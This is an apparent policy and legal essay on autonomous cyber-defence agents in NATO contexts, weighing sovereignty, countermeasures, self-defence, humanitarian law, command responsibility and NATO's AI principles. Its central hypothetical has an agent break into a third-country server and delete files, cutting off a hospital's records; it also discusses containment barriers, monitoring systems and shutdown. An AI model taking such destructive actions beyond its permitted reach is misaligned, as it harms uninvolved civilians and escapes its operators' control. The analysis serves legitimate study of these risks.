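A barrier outside the agent, such as a network with no internet connection, can contain the agent regardless of its judgement, but only if the barrier is set up correctly. One open connection or exposed password may be enough to let the agent out. The local environment at Crossed Swords is a barrier of this type. An AICA would be harder to isolate than a model in a test, because its designers want it to exchange messages with other agents and its command node whenever the radio works.

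## When an automated response becomes unlawful

Suppose an agent on a NATO member's army vehicle finds malware on the vehicle's management computer and traces it to a server in a third country. The agent breaks into the server and deletes the files it needs to start up, and the intrusion into the vehicle stops. But a local hospital keeps its patient records on the same server, and for two days its doctors cannot open them.

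An AICA restricted to its own computer could not do this, so the case assumes an agent built without that restriction. The hospital is a realistic detail. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned governments in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) that digital operations in war can have "significant unintended and incidental effects".

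The vehicle's state is responsible for the damage even though no official chose the server, because people built the agent and decided to use it. It is less clear that the damage breaks international law. Most lawyers think a state violates another's sovereignty if it permanently disables equipment there, but the hospital's server will work again once technicians reinstall its software. France's defence ministry declared in 2019 that any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means violates French sovereignty. Britain's attorney general had argued in 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule of international law, as Margulies (2020) notes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*. If the French are right, the vehicle's state needs a legal ground to excuse what its agent did.

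### Grounds for responding abroad

*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a study by Stroppa published by the CCDCOE, examines whether software could meet the conditions for countermeasures, necessity and self-defence outside armed conflict. Stroppa thought this unlikely in all three cases.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law or make amends for it. It may not involve force or serve as punishment. The harm must be proportionate to the injury, and the measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first call on the responsible state to stop. It must also announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is urgent.

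The agent on the vehicle has the internet address that the malware's instructions came from. Stroppa distinguishes this technical attribution from legal attribution, which means showing that a state instructed, directed or controlled the people responsible. The evidence for legal attribution may come from informants or other sources that the vehicle's computer can't access. Even if the agent correctly identified an enemy government as responsible, a countermeasure could excuse harm to that government, but not to the country where the server is. That might change if that country knew about the intrusion and let it continue, but the agent would have to establish this too.

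Proportionality requires the agent to weigh the injury to the vehicle against a loss to the hospital, but the agent has not detected the hospital. The duty to warn is also hard to meet when a response is fast. Stroppa argues that urgency excuses a state from announcing its planned response but not from demanding that the other side stop, though she cites a scholar who doubts that the demand is required. A government could send the demand early in a crisis, before any agent acts, but only if it already knows which state to address.

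The plea of necessity looks more promising, because a state can invoke it without knowing who is to blame, and it can excuse harm to an innocent country. It applies when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not have contributed to the situation, and its response must not seriously damage another country's essential interests.

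The hospital case fails most of these tests. One vehicle's management computer is hardly an essential national interest, and the agent could have deleted the malware from the vehicle or blocked its connection. The third country could also reply that its patients' care is an essential interest. A plea of necessity would be stronger if the malware were about to shut down a national power grid and only the server could stop it. Even then, France holds that invoking necessity is a political decision for each case, which a government cannot write into an agent's rules beforehand.

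Self-defence is the ground that clearly permits force, and it has the highest threshold. A state may invoke it only against an "armed attack", which lawyers identify by its scale and effects. An operation that kills people or causes serious destruction qualifies, but stealing data or briefly interrupting a minor service does not. Malware searching a vehicle's computer falls well short on most readings, although the United States holds that any illegal use of force may be enough. When Stroppa wrote, no state had publicly classified a cyber operation as an armed attack.

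Force in self-defence must also be a last resort, no greater than the situation demands, and prompt. An agent could easily act promptly. But if the intruders were criminals working for no government, the vehicle's state would face a dispute over whether it may use force in the country they operate from. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations prepared at the CCDCOE's invitation, would allow this if that country is "unable or unwilling" to stop them. A minority would require that country's consent or authorisation from the UN Security Council. An agent that strikes within seconds would act before anyone had asked that country for help, so there would be no way to tell whether it was unwilling.

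Stroppa found one kind of response that software could make with little legal risk. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as blocking another country's traffic or watching an intruder in a decoy system. The state need not prove who was responsible or show that its response was proportionate. An agent can do both on its own side's machines, so limiting it to those machines also mostly avoids the hardest legal questions.

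Stroppa went further and suggested that an agent might gain access to an adversary's network without using that access, and leave the next decision to the state. That seems riskier than she allows. She cites the lawyer Russell Buchan's observation that states tend to regard cyber espionage as a violation of sovereignty.

### The same server in wartime

Now suppose the vehicle's state is at war with the government behind the intrusion. It still has obligations to the third country, but its army must also follow international humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, violence against an enemy counts as an attack "whether in offence or in defence". So a commander can't avoid the rules on attack by pointing out that the agent was defending a vehicle.

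If deleting the files was an attack, the army had to aim only at military targets, take precautions to spare civilians, and not attack if it expected civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The enemy's use of the server might make it a lawful target despite the hospital, but the army would still have to weigh the hospital's loss against the military advantage.

It is harder to say whether deleting files is an act of violence. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, set out five positions on this question in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026).

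| Position | When a cyber operation is an attack | Deleting the server's files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never, because it involves no violence in itself | Not an attack |
| 1 | When someone could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy physical objects | An attack only if the army should have expected harm to patients or physical damage |
| 2 | When the loss of function is so serious that someone must replace physical parts | Not an attack, because reinstalling software is enough |
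| 3 | When it disables the system, even without physical damage | An attack |
| 4 | When it corrupts or destroys data, even if the system still works | Possibly an attack |

Liivoja knows of nobody who publicly defends position 0. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed unanimously on position 1, and most thought it already included position 2. A minority supported position 3. Several states have recently adopted position 4, and Ukraine has endorsed a combination of positions 1 and 2.

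Two NATO members in the same operation could therefore classify the same deletion differently, and only one of them would think it had to apply the rules on attack. Somebody would have to choose a position before the agent was deployed. Position 1 is the hardest to automate, because the classification depends on what will happen to patients in a building the agent has no information about, but it might appear the safest choice for a programmer because it has the widest support. Even under a narrow definition of attack, armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and medical units have special protection.

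The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross painted on an ambulance, which might help an agent to notice the hospital. Testers tried it at the 2025 Crossed Swords exercise. According to Liivoja, an attacker's software must be able to check for the emblem without revealing itself, and the hospital must be able to switch the emblem off if displaying it becomes dangerous. Only medical services that humanitarian law recognises may use it. An agent that found the emblem would have a good reason to stop, but if it found none, it could not assume that no hospital was using the server.

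### Limits on use and the commander's responsibility

Stroppa's doubts rest partly on the claim that nobody can encode human judgement in a computer program. That claim is weaker in 2026, because language models can read a file of evidence and argue about whether a response is proportionate, although that doesn't make them reliable enough to act on the answer. Her other objection, that the agent lacks facts, is stronger, because even a more intelligent agent on a jammed vehicle would have no intelligence reports and no way to ask the third country for help.

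Jensen (2020) argued in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law of war requires an analysis before an attack but does not require a human to do it, and that autonomous systems might one day do it as well as people or better. The ICRC disagrees, and wants any AI used in attacks to leave these judgements to combatants. Jensen and Stroppa disagree less than they seem to, because he was writing about what the law requires in war and she was writing about what software could manage outside it, and an army could accept his reading of the law while having no agent good enough to use.

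Margulies thought that states could make fast automated responses acceptable by mapping an adversary's networks in advance, having a second system monitor the agent, helping to repair accidental damage, and regularly reviewing the agent's performance. In return, he thought other states should allow them some leeway in judging whether a response was proportionate. He acknowledged that the law does not yet fully require these precautions, though he thought it was heading that way.

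His precautions would help somewhat in the hospital case. A second system might have spotted the patient records, and the army could have sent the hospital a repair within hours. But intruders can rent a new server at any time, so the army may have had no chance to map this one. Even with leeway over proportionality, the army would still lack a legal ground for acting against an uninvolved country. Margulies himself wrote that when a state lawfully defends itself, unintended spillover onto a third state's networks would be an unlawful use of force.

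In their chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) for the CCDCOE, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias proposed holding commanders responsible for autonomous cyber weapons by treating the weapons as subordinates, as the law treats soldiers. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of the subordinates' crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court also requires a causal link between the commander's failure and the crime.

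A commander who deployed the agent could not use ignorance of computers as an excuse. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to learn what their weapons can do, question the reports they receive and install better software when it becomes available. But they accept that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that acts too fast to supervise or that works where no message can reach it, and give Stuxnet as an example. They also say that a reasonable commander might not deploy such a weapon without testing it or being able to predict what it will do.

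That is a difficulty for an AICA, which its designers intended for vehicles that lose contact. Buchan and Tsagourias propose restricting the weapon beforehand to named targets, certain networks and a fixed period, which makes its behaviour more predictable. An agent restricted to the vehicle's own network would not have reached the hospital's server.

The comparison with a soldier is also strained. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and many war crimes require intent, which a court would struggle to find in software. The comparison does not cover the same case in peacetime, because a war crime requires an armed conflict.

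Abhimanyu George Jain, in another chapter of the same book, doubted that prosecuting individuals is always the right aim. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was only careless about the hospital would probably escape conviction. Judges can infer intent if the outcome was so nearly certain that any reasonable commander must have foreseen it. In other cases, Jain preferred to hold the state responsible, because the cause is more likely to be poor training or a flawed system than one malicious officer. This seems right for the hospital, which would benefit more from government compensation than from an officer's trial. Holding the state responsible also gives it a reason to restrict its agents, but the original strike remains unlawful even if the state pays for the damage.

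### What NATO's principles add

On 21 October 2021, NATO (2021) announced that its defence ministers had agreed the alliance's first strategy for artificial intelligence. Its six principles of responsible use are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The first, quoted by Paganini (2021) in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, commits members to follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable". Members already had to follow that law, and applying it to the hospital's server still depends on how the disputes over sovereignty and the meaning of an attack are resolved.

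Governability also calls for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An AICA can meet this requirement while its command node has a connection. Without one, the crew, if there is one, could still switch off the vehicle's computer. But they would first have to know that something had gone wrong, and in the hospital case they would see the vehicle working normally again.

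Builders could also give the agent a timer, or the self-deletion that De Lucia and colleagues proposed. It is debatable whether an automatic shutdown satisfies the principle of governability, because it would stop only the kinds of unintended behaviour that the builders had foreseen. An agent cut off from its operators satisfies the principle more easily if its reach is so small that a delay in switching it off does little harm.

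In October 2022, NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, where members work out how to put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022). In its autonomy plan of the same year, NATO stated that all six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI. In the plan, it also endorsed the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the parties to a UN weapons convention had adopted in 2019. The parties affirmed in those principles that humanitarian law applies in full to such weapons.

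The revised strategy of 2024 is more practical. In it, NATO promised standards, assessment templates and a network of test centres to determine whether an AI system can be used safely and in line with the principles. A test centre could put an AICA on a simulated network that includes a hospital and observe what it does. But the strategy also calls it "vital" to use the new technologies as soon as possible, so testers may be pressed to finish quickly.

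Member governments "committed" to the principles, which are politically binding but not a treaty. The published texts set no penalty for ignoring them and give the review board no power to stop a deployment. The principles don't mention counter-attack, so they forbid it only when the law already does. The full 2021 strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out, so the unpublished text could contain a stricter rule.

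### How NATO gets others to attack

NATO has no offensive cyber weapons of its own. At their Brussels summit in July 2018, members agreed on how to bring "sovereign cyber effects" into NATO operations. A NATO commander who wants an enemy server disabled asks for that effect. A willing member then carries out the operation with its own people and tools, and keeps control of it.

This procedure is slower than an agent, but it gives several people a chance to ask who else uses the server. An agent that attacked from a national vehicle would bypass those people. The vehicle's country would be responsible, and its allies might not learn of the attack until the third country complained.

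The agentic AI promised in the US cyber strategy of March 2026 could let Washington offer NATO more. The strategy would not change the conditions for acting abroad, since a government's own policy cannot excuse harm to another country. Britain's planned Cyber Shield raises fewer problems because its agents would work on British systems. They would need one of the legal grounds only if they followed an intruder onto a computer abroad.

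Governments can still change the law more gradually. Liivoja considers a new treaty on the conduct of war unrealistic for now and expects the rules to develop through military guidance, national legislation and the legal positions that states publish. Stroppa found that states had said nothing about how the law applies to autonomous cyber agents. If a government used one to disable a foreign server and publicly defended the decision, its defence and any objections from other governments would help set the rule for everyone.
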